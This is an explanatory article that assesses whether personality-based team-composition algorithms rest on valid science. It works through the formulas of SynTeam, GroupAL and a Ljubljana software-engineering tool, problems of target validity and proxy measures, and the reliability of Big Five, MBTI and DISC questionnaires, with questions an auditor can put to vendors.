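# Do Algorithms That Compose Teams by Personality Rest on Valid Science?

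## What these tools do and what must be true for them to work

Team composition is the mix of characteristics of the people in a team. A composition tool is software that uses personality scores to assign people to teams or recommend assignments. Teachers use such tools to split classes into project groups, and vendors sell them to employers, promising better teamwork or results. The idea combines computer science and psychology. *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams* (Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues, 2016) reviewed work on teams in both fields and found that computer scientists had worked on grouping algorithms while mostly disregarding what psychologists knew about teams, and that psychologists had studied what makes teams perform but disregarded the algorithms.

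Suppose a company has forty employees and eight projects that need five people each. The employees spend 15 minutes on an online personality questionnaire. The manager then receives a list of eight proposed teams, each with a compatibility score. The software turns the answers into this list in four stages.

### From a questionnaire to a list of teams

The tool first scores each person's personality. Most research on teams uses the Big Five, five broad traits that each range between two poles. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) defines them as openness (intellectual curiosity versus conventionality), conscientiousness (organisation versus carelessness), extraversion (sociability versus reserve), agreeableness (cooperation versus antagonism) and neuroticism (emotional volatility versus stability). Some questionnaires reverse neuroticism and report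 emotional stability instead. Each employee gets five scores, such as 3.8 out of 5 for extraversion.

Other tools rely on a type test, a questionnaire that sorts people into categories instead of scoring them on a scale. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) uses four either-or pairs, such as extraversion or introversion, which gives sixteen possible types. DISC has four types, which Crystal's *How to Design a Well-Rounded Team with DISC* describes as driven and dominant (D), enthusiastic and optimistic (I), attentive and patient (S), and detailed and analytical (C). Belbin's theory names nine roles within a team, including coordinator, implementer and completer–finisher, and holds that every team should cover them all.

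Categories are easy to explain to a manager, but they discard information, since someone who leans slightly towards extraversion gets the same letter as a strong extravert. *Synergistic Team Composition* (Andrejczuk, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2019) therefore keeps the four MBTI dimensions but scores each on a scale from −1 to +1, using twenty questions, five per dimension. Some software skips the questionnaire and infers a personality score from a résumé, profile, text or video.

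The second stage turns the members' scores into a score for the team. Take a team of four whose agreeableness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, are 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0. There are three common ways to reduce these to one number:

| Team score | What it is | This team |
|---|---|---|
| Team mean | the average | 3.5 |
| Team variability | the spread, here the standard deviation (roughly, how far members typically are from the mean) | 0.94 |
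| Team minimum | the lowest score | 2.0 |

A team of four people who all scored 3.5 would have the same mean, but no variability and a minimum of 3.5. A tool that uses only the mean would rate the two teams equally, while one that uses the minimum would rate the second team much higher. Some tools instead rate how well each pair of members should get along, then combine the ratings.

However the tool divides the company's forty people into eight teams of five, the average of the team means stays the same, so raising one team's mean agreeableness lowers another's. Regrouping can, however, improve the teams' minimums and variability across the whole company. But to get the highest total of team minimums, the tool would have to rank all forty people by agreeableness and divide the list into fives. Few managers would approve the result, because it puts the five least agreeable employees in one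 team.

Third, the tool searches for the best partition, which is a division of all forty people that puts everyone in exactly one team. The number of ways to staff eight projects with five people each has 32 digits, so no computer can try them one by one. An exact method uses mathematics to rule out most of the possibilities and guarantees the best answer, but it slows down sharply as classes and teams grow. A heuristic method starts from a reasonable set of teams and keeps improving it until time runs out. Andrejczuk and colleagues built one of each. In the worst cases, their heuristic, SynTeam, found teams worth between 75% and 95% of the best possible score. This is evidence that the search works, but no amount of computing can show whether teams with high scores go on to do better work.

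In the last stage, the tool either assigns people to teams or recommends assignments that someone can change. The difference is smaller than product descriptions suggest, because if a manager accepts every recommendation without reading it, the recommendations become the assignments.

### Where people meet them

Classrooms are the best-documented setting. *EDUTEAMS* (Vendrell and Sierra, 2025) describes a free platform of the same name, developed at Spain's national research council (CSIC), that carries out all four stages. Students give their gender and answer short personality and intelligence questionnaires, which takes 15 to 20 minutes including registration. The software rates possible teams on how well their members cover the task and on their balance of personality and gender, then tries to divide the class so that no team is much stronger than another. The teacher can adjust the proposal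 and ask which criteria led to it. Vendrell and Sierra, who work at the institute that developed the platform, report better cohesion and performance. They acknowledge that the evidence so far comes mainly from pilot studies and that controlled research is still needed. A large pilot in Catalonia was planned for 2026. *An artificial intelligence tool for heterogeneous team formation in the classroom* (2016) describes another tool, which uses Belbin roles.

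Only a minority of automated team-composition systems consider personality. According to *TeamUp* (2026), which presents a system for matching students to projects, most aim narrowly at covering the required skills.

*Personality matters* (2016) reports an experiment in online crowd work, where strangers come together for a short task. Of its 14 five-person teams, some had a balance of DISC types and others had a surplus of leader types. A newer variant pairs people with AI agents. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) instructed agents to have different personalities and set them to work with 1,258 people.

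It is harder to find out how workplace tools work. According to CSIC's *A Computational Approach to Foster Diverse Teams*, CSIC also offers its classroom technology to personnel departments, under the name Edu2com. In an article from SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, the consultant Deborah Perry Piscione said that AI team-building products analyse personality traits alongside skills, communication styles and performance data. Schneeberger, Mosbacher and colleagues (2025) describe one tool still in development in *AI-Driven Team Matching Using a Novel Personality Profile*. They collected 110 personality profiles in Vienna and had 83 pairs of superiors and employees rate their cooperation. Their software predicts that rating. Its target, the quantity a tool predicts or maximises, is therefore how well two people say they work together, which may or may not be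 related to how much they get done.

Vendors claim that their tools improve how teams work. AssessFirst's *Build High-Performing Teams* says that clients report 32% higher team performance scores, 24% faster project delivery, and a 41% rise in engagement over six months. AssessFirst does not state how many clients these figures cover, what it compared them with, or who scored the performance. Without a comparison, the 32% rise could come from the tool, a new manager, or easier projects. The web page also still contains a line of placeholder Latin. Crystal claims that a balanced team will help the whole group "make better decisions", but gives no figures. An auditor can start testing these claims by asking the vendor for the study behind each one.

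Reliable figures on how many organisations compose teams this way do not seem to exist. Recent surveys measure algorithmic management, a much wider category that covers any software that automates or supports a manager's tasks. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of such software. The share who said their firm had at least one was 90% in the United States, an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The 15 uses include allocating work activities but not composing teams by personality. Even for the wider category, the figures depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, compared several surveys. One found algorithmic management in 14.5% of firms, another found that it affected 42.3%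 of EU workers, and a third put that share at 51.3%.

Burleigh (2025), in *Gen Alpha may never have to write a résumé*, states that about 80% of Fortune 500 companies use personality tests and credits the figure to a 2023 Deloitte report. But Mendoza (2021) gave the same figure two years before that report and credited *Psychology Today*. By contrast, 14% of human resources professionals in a 2024 SHRM survey said that they relied on personality assessments in hiring, according to Truity's *If Personality is So Important, Why Shouldn’t We Hire for It?*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts companies that use a test for any purpose and the second counts professionals who use one in hiring. Neither measures team composition, so the 80% figure doesn't support a vendor's claim that composition tools are standard practice.

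### Reading the evidence

Five terms come up whenever someone defends or attacks these tools.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. An employee who fills in a reliable questionnaire today and again in three weeks will get nearly the same score both times. If the questionnaire is unreliable, the company would get different teams depending on the day it asked. The approach also assumes that the trait itself is stable. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes traits as characteristics that experience and training are not thought to change. That must be close to true if a company scores people once and uses the results to staff projects for a year.

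Validity is how far evidence supports interpreting a score in a given way and using it for a given purpose. A highly reliable measure can still be invalid for a particular purpose, as shoe size would be for predicting cooperation. Because validity depends on the use, evidence that a questionnaire starts good conversations at a workshop does not support using it to decide who works with whom.

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between them, and at 1 they rise together along an exact straight line. Its square is the share of variance they have in common. If team mean conscientiousness correlated with performance at 0.30, the shared part would be 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9% of the variation in performance between teams. A correlation does not show what causes what. Agreeable people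 may make a team succeed, but people on successful teams may also describe themselves as more agreeable, or a good manager may both attract conscientious staff and run projects well.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Two meta-analyses dominate this subject, one by Peeters and colleagues in 2006 and one by Bell in 2007. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* summarizes them as showing that a higher minimum agreeableness score within a team is associated with better performance, and more variability in agreeableness with worse performance. Pooling makes an estimate steadier, but if the original studies only observed existing teams, the pooled result is still a correlation. The two findings are also not enough to form teams from. A tool that applied both literally and considered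 nothing else would rank the forty employees by agreeableness and divide the list into groups of five.

Random assignment uses chance to decide who gets which treatment, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Ju and Aral randomly set each AI agent high or low on each of the Big Five traits, but they could only measure their human participants' personalities. Their experiment can therefore show how the agents' personalities affected the work, while its findings about people's personalities remain correlations, as Ju and Aral point out. An employer can use the same method by randomly choosing which rounds of projects use the tool's teams and which use teams formed in the usual way.

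### The five claims

Every composition tool depends on five assumptions. Each assumption needs its own evidence, but vendors often present evidence for one as if it supported the others.

1. The scores measure personality. The questionnaire, or the software that stands in for it, must be reliable, and its scores must reflect the traits they name and not, say, a wish to look good in front of the boss.

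2. Team personality predicts performance. Teams with a certain mean, spread or minimum must do measurably better than others, at the kind of work the company does.

3. Changing the composition changes performance. Prediction is not enough here, partly because a correlation may have another cause and partly because the staff are fixed. If performance simply rose in step with the team mean, by the same amount on every project, reshuffling the forty employees would move good results from one project to another and leave the company's total where it was. The gain has to come from somewhere else, such as the way members combine or the match between a team and its task.

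4. The tool beats cheaper ways of forming teams. The company could draw lots, let people choose their colleagues, trust the manager or match on skills and calendars. A tool that only does better than a bad method has not earned its licence fee, or the personal data it collects.

5. Its costs do not fall unfairly on some groups. Somebody ends up on the weaker team or the duller project. In the Vienna data of Schneeberger and colleagues, women described themselves as less assertive and more disciplined than men did, so a formula that rewarded assertiveness could sort people partly by sex without ever using sex as an input. A substantially lower rate of favourable outcomes for one protected group than for another is called adverse impact, and it counts as such whatever anyone intended.

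## Finding out what the tool maximises

An auditor cannot test any of these five claims without knowing what the software computes. The vendor should hand over the objective function, the formula the tool uses to score a possible set of teams, with all its weights. The auditor also needs to know what the target is, who measured it and in which teams. The vendor should also provide evidence, which is harder to supply, that a higher score on either the objective function or the target goes with better work.

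Some vendors will refuse to disclose what their tool maximises. An auditor can still learn a lot by entering invented employees, changing one answer at a time and watching how the proposed teams change. Researchers usually publish their formulas, and those of three academic tools show what an auditor may find.

### SynTeam: a formula made of rules

SynTeam, the classroom heuristic that Andrejczuk and colleagues built, maximises what they call "synergistic value". The designers calculate this value from rules about what makes a good team, rather than measuring it in working teams. They took many of these rules from Douglass Wilde, who had used personality questionnaires to form teams at Stanford.

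The four MBTI-style scores, from −1 to +1, cover sensing or intuition (SN), thinking or feeling (TF), extraversion or introversion (EI) and perception or judgment (PJ). In the formula, positive numbers on the last three mean thinking, extraversion and judgment. Take an invented team of four:

| Student | SN | TF | EI | PJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alba (woman) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bruno (man) | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
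| Carla (woman) | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| David (man) | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Four parts add up to the team's "congeniality":

| Part | Formula | This team |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of outlook | standard deviation of SN × standard deviation of TF | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| One extraverted, thinking, judging member | 0.11 × the highest total of TF + EI + PJ (Alba's), or 0 if no total is positive | 0.11 × 2.0 = 0.22 |
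| One introvert | 0.33 × the strongest introversion (David's), or 0 if there is no introvert | 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.20 |
| Gender balance | 0.33 × sin(π × share of women) | 0.33 × 1 = 0.33 |
| Congeniality | sum | 1.05 |

The sine equals 1 when half the members are women and 0 when all members have the same gender. Four women with these same personalities would therefore score 0.72 instead of 1.05. The largest part of this team's score comes from its gender mix rather than personality, which an auditor would not guess from the questionnaire.

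The rest of the formula covers skills. The teacher lists the skills a task needs, each with a required level from 0 to 1 and a weight, and the software assigns each skill to a team member. It deducts points if that student is below the required level, and also if they are above it, because Andrejczuk and colleagues expect over-qualified students to lose interest. Suppose the task needs four equally important skills at level 0.6, and the students assigned to them have levels of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The surplus and the shortfall are both 0.2. The formula divides each by eight (by four for the weight of the skill, and by two because one student covers it) to get 0.025. If surplus and shortfall count equally, the team's proficiency is 1 − (0.5 × 0.025 + 0.5 × 0.025) = 0.975.

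A weight called λ (lambda) then combines the two halves. When λ is 0.8, the team's synergistic value is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 1.05 = 0.99.

Personality and gender can move a team's score two and a half times as far as skills can, even when a teacher sets λ at 0.8, probably expecting skills to count for 80% of the result. Andrejczuk and colleagues noticed that nearly all teams had a proficiency between 0.9 and 1.0, while congeniality ranged from 0 to 1. Moving from the bottom to the top of these ranges therefore adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the score for proficiency and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for congeniality. An auditor should check how much each part varies between teams, because the weights alone can mislead.

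To score a whole class, the software multiplies the values of all its teams. Two teams at 0.9 score 0.81, while teams at 1.2 and 0.6 score only 0.72, although both pairs add up to 1.8. Multiplying therefore favours dividing the class into teams of about equal strength. The exact method first scores every possible team, and 48 students can form 12,271,512 different teams of six. SynTeam instead starts from random teams. It picks two, finds the best way to redivide their members, keeps the result if it raises the class's score, then repeats with another two. It also occasionally tries swapping single students, and it stops after a run of attempts without improvement.

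The researchers generated 31,440 test problems from the data of 210 real students, and SynTeam came close to the optimum on them. That optimum is only the highest possible score on this formula. SynTeam would come just as close if gender balance and a strong extravert made no difference to a project.

The main evidence linking the formula to performance is Wilde's record. According to Andrejczuk and colleagues, his method tripled Stanford's success in winning Lincoln Foundation prizes within a decade. Prizes are a real outcome, but a lot else can change in ten years, including the teaching, the projects and the number of teams that enter. There is less evidence for the weights, which the designers chose to make the parts about equally important and did not fit to any results. In an earlier version, they had set the weight on gender at 0.1 so that it would count for less than the other parts.

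Andrejczuk and colleagues did test that earlier version in a classroom, and reported the results in 2017. SynTeam divided two classes of 24 pupils at a state school near Barcelona into 16 teams of three, without considering skills, and the teams spent a week on an interdisciplinary project. The researchers then ranked the teams by their members' marks and measured how far several predicted rankings were from this one, with 0 meaning the same order. A random order scored 0.42. The teachers' predictions, based on rating each team's prospects from 1 to 10, scored 0.28. SynTeam's formula came closest, at 0.15, when competence had 80% of the weight.

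The researchers calculated the competence scores from the pupils' marks in their school subjects, so the formula's success against the teachers mostly shows that pupils with good marks get good marks. The formula beat the teachers only when competence had more than 20% of the weight, so the setting used to form the teams did not beat them. The figure of 0.15 comes from 16 teams and is the best of several settings, picked after the results were in. SynTeam formed every team, so there were no others to compare them with, and the pupils might have done as well or better in teams that their teachers put together.

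The 2019 article contains only computing tests, and the later evidence from EduTeams, which lets teachers run SynTeam, comes mainly from pilot studies.

### GroupAL: alike or different

*The Group Formation Problem* (Konert, Burlak and Steinmetz, 2014) describes GroupAL, an algorithm that accepts any list of characteristics. For each one, the user sets a weight and decides whether group members should be alike or different.

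GroupAL first rates pairs of students. Suppose a user wants group members to differ in extraversion and be alike in conscientiousness, and weights the two traits equally. Two students score 0.9 and 0.2 on extraversion, and 0.8 and 0.6 on conscientiousness. The algorithm adds the weighted difference in extraversion (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35) and subtracts the weighted difference in conscientiousness (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10). It then adds 0.5 to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, so this pair gets 0.75. If the user reverses the two settings, the same pair gets 0.25.

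The group index is the average score of all the pairs in a group, divided by 1 plus the standard deviation of those scores. If a third student joins who is identical to the second, the three pairs score 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50. Their average is 0.67 and their standard deviation 0.12, so the group index is 0.67 ÷ 1.12 = 0.60. The division lowers the score of a group in which one person fits badly. The cohort index applies the same formula to the group indices, so it is lower for a class in which some groups are much better matched than others. GroupAL forms groups by adding one student at a time. It either picks the student who most raises a given group's index or puts a given student in the group whose index gains most.

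All three indices use only the differences between people's scores, not how high the scores are. A group of equally careless students is as good a match on conscientiousness as a group of equally diligent ones. If a company believes that conscientious teams do better work, GroupAL does not maximise what the company cares about.

Konert and colleagues compared GroupAL with four other programs on computer-generated data for 500 participants, repeated 100 times. GroupAL usually scored best, but mostly on its own index. It also beat a program called TeamMaker on TeamMaker's measure, which is better evidence that it searches well but is not evidence about learning. The designers wrote that a field study was needed to prove that learners benefit. Randomised trials with GroupAL came only after they had settled the index.

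Teachers who use GroupAL through Moodle, an online learning platform, do not set each trait themselves. Röpke, Konert and colleagues (2016), in *MoodlePeers*, describe a plugin in which the teacher picks one of three kinds of group:

| Kind of group | Personality | Other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Project | different, except that members are alike in conscientiousness | different prior knowledge, similar motivation and goals |
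| Homework | the same as for projects | different prior knowledge, learning styles and goals |
| Presentation | not used | similar preferences for a topic |

The teacher can edit the proposed groups, but only a developer can change the criteria. Any school can get what appears to be the same plugin through Moodle's *Group formation* (2023).

Röpke and colleagues give reasons for two of the traits. They argue that group members should differ in extraversion because it is linked to leadership, and should be alike in conscientiousness because they have to agree on their goals. They give no reason for mixing agreeable and disagreeable people, which was associated with worse performance in the meta-analyses by Peeters and Bell. Röpke and colleagues say that how all these factors interact is an open research question, but a teacher who clicks on "project groups" sees only the preset.

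### How satisfaction comes to stand for performance

The third tool is based on data from real teams. *A Data-Driven Approach to Team Formation in Software Engineering Based on Personality Traits* (2023) describes a course at the University of Ljubljana in which 157 students worked in 31 teams of five or six. They answered a 41-item Big Five questionnaire and then completed four project phases over three months. After each phase, teaching assistants graded every student and the students judged their teammates. The researchers averaged the grades to measure each team's performance. Members of the better-performing half of the teams were more conscientious, more extraverted and less neurotic than members of the other half.

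The tool was meant to form teams that perform better, but its predictive model estimates whether one student will be satisfied with another. To link satisfaction to performance, the researchers used students' ratings of their teammates on a scale from −2 to +2. A team's average rating correlated with its grades at 0.39 in the second phase and 0.32 in the fourth (15% and 10% of shared variance), but there was no such link in the other two phases. The researchers suggest that satisfaction fell in the third phase because grades did. If so, satisfaction is partly a result of performance rather than a cause of it.

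Thirty-one teams are also too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.04 to 0.65 for the first correlation and from −0.04 to 0.61 for the second, so the true link could be strong or practically absent. A study needs about 85 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30.

The researchers then dropped the ratings because they were inconsistent and most students had rated their teammates very favourably, perhaps to protect their grades. They instead trained the model on rankings, in which each student ordered the team's members from most to least satisfactory. Ranking stopped students from placing everyone at the top, but it created two other problems. The reported correlations with performance were calculated from the ratings, so they don't support the use of ranks. Also, because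 somebody in every team has to come first and somebody last, the ranks add up to much the same total in a happy team as in a miserable one, and a company can't use them to tell which kind of team it should want more of.

The model's predictions were correct 74% of the time. Its most important input was each student's share of the team's code, not personality. Nobody knows that share before a team starts work, so the tool gives everyone the same value when it forms new teams. The 74% was therefore measured with information that the tool lacks when it forms teams. The researchers trained the model on 2,486 judgements and tested it on 622, which is so close to an exact 80:20 split that they probably divided the data by judgement and not by team. If so, most of the students in the test data were also in the training data, which probably inflated the accuracy further. An auditor should ask for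 the model's accuracy on entirely new teams, using only the inputs that a manager will have.

The tool feeds the predictions into a simulated annealing search, which starts with random teams and swaps two students at a time, keeping any swap that raises the total score. Early on it also accepts some swaps that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set of teams. The score has four parts: conscientiousness (weight 2), extraversion (1), low neuroticism (1) and predicted satisfaction (0.75), which has the smallest weight even though its model is the most elaborate piece of the tool. Each part is the average across all teams minus the spread between them. Regrouping a fixed class hardly changes the average of a trait, so for three of the four parts the search can only make the teams more similar to each other.

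The search produced teams with an average score of 2.14, compared with 1.70 for both the real teams from the course and random ones. The researchers conclude that their model helped to form "better-performing teams", but none of the new teams did any programming. A vendor with the same data could advertise the 26% higher score as 26% better teams. Before paying for a field trial, an auditor could request a much cheaper check of whether real teams with higher scores on the formula also get higher grades. The check should use a later year's course, because the researchers chose the parts of the formula after seeing the data from this one.

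### Questions to ask of a target

Satisfaction is a construct, something people can't observe directly and must infer from answers, ratings or records. Cohesion, engagement and culture fit are constructs too, and so is performance when it means a manager's opinion. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harmful systems go wrong when designers treat a convenient measurement as if it were the construct. Their clearest example is American software that chose patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment as a stand-in for their need for it. Black patients had cost less than others with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. The software could predict cost very accurately and still choose the wrong patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems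 in Social Systems* (2025) calls this a "proxy-construct mismatch".

Convenience plays a large part in the choice of target. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose targets. They worked with the data they already had, rather than defining the construct first and then collecting data, as most textbooks advise. They weighed validity against simplicity, cost, ease of prediction and the chance to reuse the target elsewhere. If a target proved too hard to predict, they might swap it for another. The Ljubljana researchers had a respectable reason to swap ratings for ranks. But evidence for the old target does not carry over to the new one, and a vendor who has made such a swap may still quote the old evidence.

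Jacobs and Wallach bring together one test of reliability and seven aspects of validity. Applied to the target of a composition tool, they lead to these questions:

| Aspect | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | If nothing has changed in a team, does it get nearly the same score two weeks later? |
| Face validity | Do the teams with the best scores look like good teams to people who know them? |
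| Content validity | What exactly does the word mean here, and does the measure cover all of that and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with a well-tested measure of the same thing? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score really track something else, such as friendship, seniority or sex? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict results that did not go into it, such as deadlines met or errors found by customers? |
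| Hypothesis validity | Does it behave as theory would lead one to expect, for example by falling after a serious conflict? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people, and to the score, once the company acts on it? |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a target does not have to pass all eight rows perfectly. Different targets tend to do poorly on different rows.

The weak point of a tool that maximises cohesion is predictive validity. Members who enjoy each other's company may work well together, or may avoid telling each other that the plan is bad. The vendor therefore needs evidence that cohesion is associated with better results in the kind of work the client does. A client may reasonably want cohesion for its own sake, because staff would be happier, but then the vendor should advertise the tool as a way to make staff happier, not to speed up projects.

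Engagement surveys have a problem with discriminant validity. Pay, workload and a new boss can all change the answers, so a tool introduced at the same time as a pay rise will look good. The surveys can also be manipulated. Jacobs and Wallach describe how schools and teachers who were judged on pupils' test scores manipulated the scores or taught to the test. Managers whose bonus depends on engagement have a similar reason to pressure their staff to give positive answers.

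Culture fit fails earliest, at content validity, because people mean different things by it. One manager may mean shared values and another a similar sense of humour. If the vendor trained the software on past hiring decisions or on who got on with the existing staff, "fit" may just mean resembling the people who already work there. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test that can help check whether software is predicting something it shouldn't. The auditor names a legitimate outcome, such as whether a project finished on time, and something the software should not be predicting, such as the employee's sex. The test adjusts the software's predictions to each and compares the errors. The software passes only if its errors are clearly smaller for the legitimate outcome. In an example from university admissions, an algorithm passed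 for gender but not for race. A failure doesn't prove a fault, because there may be too little data, and the test works only for software that gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Even so, a vendor should not sell a "fit" score as a measure of fit without being able to show that it predicts good work better than it predicts sex.

Managers' ratings are closer to performance than the other three, but they depend on the manager as well as the team, so the auditor should ask how well different managers agree about the same team. In the Vienna study by Schneeberger and colleagues, superiors and employees rated their own cooperation. A superior who likes deferential staff could report excellent cooperation from people who never point out a mistake. Ratings are even less useful if managers have already seen the tool's compatibility scores, because a manager who has read that a team is a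 92% match may be more inclined to judge it harmonious.

The auditor should also ask how the teams in the data were formed, because their outcomes depend on past decisions. *Measurement and Fairness* deals mainly with what a number means, but the later *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) explains that risks recorded under the old way of deciding can differ from risks under a new one. If managers have always kept two difficult colleagues apart, the data don't show what happens when software puts them together.

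### When the answers predict themselves

Some evidence is circular. A vendor might send employees a single questionnaire that asks both whether they are outgoing and whether their team works well together, find a correlation of 0.30, and conclude that outgoing people make better teams. But some people give cheerful answers to everything. If sociability and teamwork were unrelated, and this habit accounted for 30% of the variation in each set of answers, the two scores would still correlate at 0.30. A tool that maximised this target would then select people who answer questionnaires cheerfully.

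More respondents will not help, because the habit is in everyone's answers. The vendor needs a target from another source, preferably collected later, such as delivery records, error counts, or ratings by clients who have never seen the personality scores. Jacobs and Wallach likewise define predictive validity by outcomes that are not already part of the measure.

A compatibility score can also be circular without a second set of questions. If the software forms teams by maximising compatibility and the vendor then reports that compatibility has risen, the vendor has shown only that the search works. Agreement with a competitor's score proves little more if both products use self-descriptions and apply similar rules. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create "a false sense of security". Their example is crime-prediction scores that agree because they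 all count arrests, and so miss crimes that never led to one.

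## Checking the personality questionnaire

SynTeam, GroupAL and the Ljubljana tool all calculate from people's answers to a questionnaire. If those answers change from one month to the next, or reflect something other than personality, even a well-chosen target will not produce good teams. Vendors often respond to this concern with a single reliability figure, and the auditor should find out which kind of reliability it measures.

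Internal consistency, usually reported as Cronbach's alpha, measures how closely answers to questions about the same trait agree in a single sitting. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Alpha is easier to obtain because people answer only once, but it cannot replace a retest. An employee might give consistently gloomy answers in a bad week and consistently cheerful ones a month later, and alpha would be high both times. A common rule of thumb is that each figure should be at least 0.70.

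### Big Five questionnaires, long and short

The Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) has 60 questions, 12 for each trait. Soto (2020), in *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?*, reports its alphas for 6,126 American adults, and all five are comfortably above 0.70. Many tools ask far fewer questions, to save time. A standard formula (Spearman–Brown) predicts what happens to alpha when a questionnaire gets shorter and the remaining questions are no better or worse than the ones that went:

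| Trait | 12 questions (Soto's data) | 6 questions (predicted) | 3 questions (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Agreeableness | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Openness | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Designers of short forms keep the questions that work best, so a good short form may beat these predictions. It may also reach a high alpha by asking nearly the same question three times, in which case it measures a narrower trait. But in Soto's survey, eleven of the twelve four-question scales for tendencies such as mistrust and impulsivity had an alpha below 0.50, including the workaholism scale at 0.16.

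Agreeableness is the least consistent of the five traits at every questionnaire length. This is a problem for composition tools because the best-known findings about teams concern agreeableness. The problem is worse for tools that use the team minimum, because the whole team's score then depends on one person's answers.

### Why so many people change their MBTI type

Critics and defenders of the MBTI quote figures that seem to contradict each other. EBSCO's *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* cites a 1996 study in which only 50% of people got the same type when they retook the test within nine months. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Instrument* reports retest correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 on the four scales for 1,721 adults who took the test twice, 6 to 15 weeks apart. Those correlations are respectable for any personality questionnaire.

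A questionnaire can have high retest correlations and still give many people a different type the second time. If the scores on each scale follow a bell curve, with the cut between the two letters in the middle, 20% of people get the other letter on a retest at a correlation of 0.81, and 17% do at 0.86. A person keeps their type only if all four letters stay the same. If the scales vary independently, that happens for 41% to 47% of people. In the company with forty employees, between 21 and 24 would get a different type, although nobody's personality had changed.

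The people who switch are mostly those near the cut. Take three employees, with true extraversion scores on a scale from 1 to 5 and a cut at 3.0:

| Employee | True score | Correct label | Chance of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 2.95 | introvert | 44% |
| Farid | 3.05 | extravert | 44% |
| Greta | 4.00 | extravert | 0.1% |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 0.8 across the staff and a reliability of 0.84, which give a typical measurement error of 0.32 points. Elena and Farid are almost equally extraverted, yet their correct labels are opposites, while Farid shares a label with Greta, who is nearly a full point away. About one time in five, the test would reverse the correct labels, making Elena the extravert and Farid the introvert. A tool designed to put one introvert in each team would be choosing between them almost at random.

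Sorting people into two halves also weakens any link between the trait and performance. When scores follow a bell curve, the correlation shrinks by about a fifth and the shared variance by about a third. SynTeam avoids this loss by using scales.

The Myers & Briggs Foundation replies that critics are judging the MBTI by the wrong theory. In its view, people prefer one side or the other, and the MBTI identifies the preference without measuring how much of it they have. This doesn't help a composition tool, which still has to treat Elena and Farid as opposites. The theory can also be checked, because if people really came in two kinds, few would score near the cutoff and few would switch sides when retested. The Foundation adds that trait questionnaires have trouble as well, since a 2016 review by Gnambs found that a Big Five instrument had good reliability in some samples and poor reliability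 in others. That point is fair, and it is a reason to ask for evidence on the exact questionnaire in a similar workforce.

The latest large review of the MBTI is more favorable than the test's reputation among academics would suggest. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, collected 193 studies of one version of the test, with 57,170 participants. Internal consistency was high, from 0.845 to 0.921, and the scores agreed well with similar scales from six other personality instruments. So the questions do measure something real. But only ten of the studies reported internal consistency, while 178 reported how common each type was. Outside the publisher's manual, Erford and colleagues found no retest studies and none that tested whether the questions group into four scales as the theory requires. The Foundation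 says the analysis left out several retest studies from the early 2000s. Even so, the evidence on whether people get the same result when they retake the test, which matters most to a composition tool, comes largely from the publisher.

### DISC and Belbin roles

Several companies sell different questionnaires under the name DISC (one spells it DiSC), and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. Truity reports alphas of 0.70 to 0.80 for the four scales of a short version and calls this "a solid level of reliability". The lowest, 0.702, barely meets the 0.70 rule of thumb. If retest correlations were only as high as these alphas, between 21% and 25% of people would move from one half of any given scale to the other.

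Vendors tend to stress the size of their samples. A later Truity report uses 43,516 people, everyone who completed its DISC test in February 2024. Cloverleaf, which sells a different version, describes an "independent analysis" of 48,158 people, but it did the analysis itself, on its own users. Samples this large are enough to estimate alpha to two decimal places, but they can't be used to measure retest reliability unless some of the same people answered twice. The users of a website also may not resemble a client's staff.

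Everything DiSC's *Calling All Skeptics* answers critics by pointing out that no instrument is perfectly reliable or valid, and that it is more sensible to ask how much evidence supports it. That is right, and the vendor is responsible for providing that evidence. Independent reviews of DISC as large as Erford's seem hard to find.

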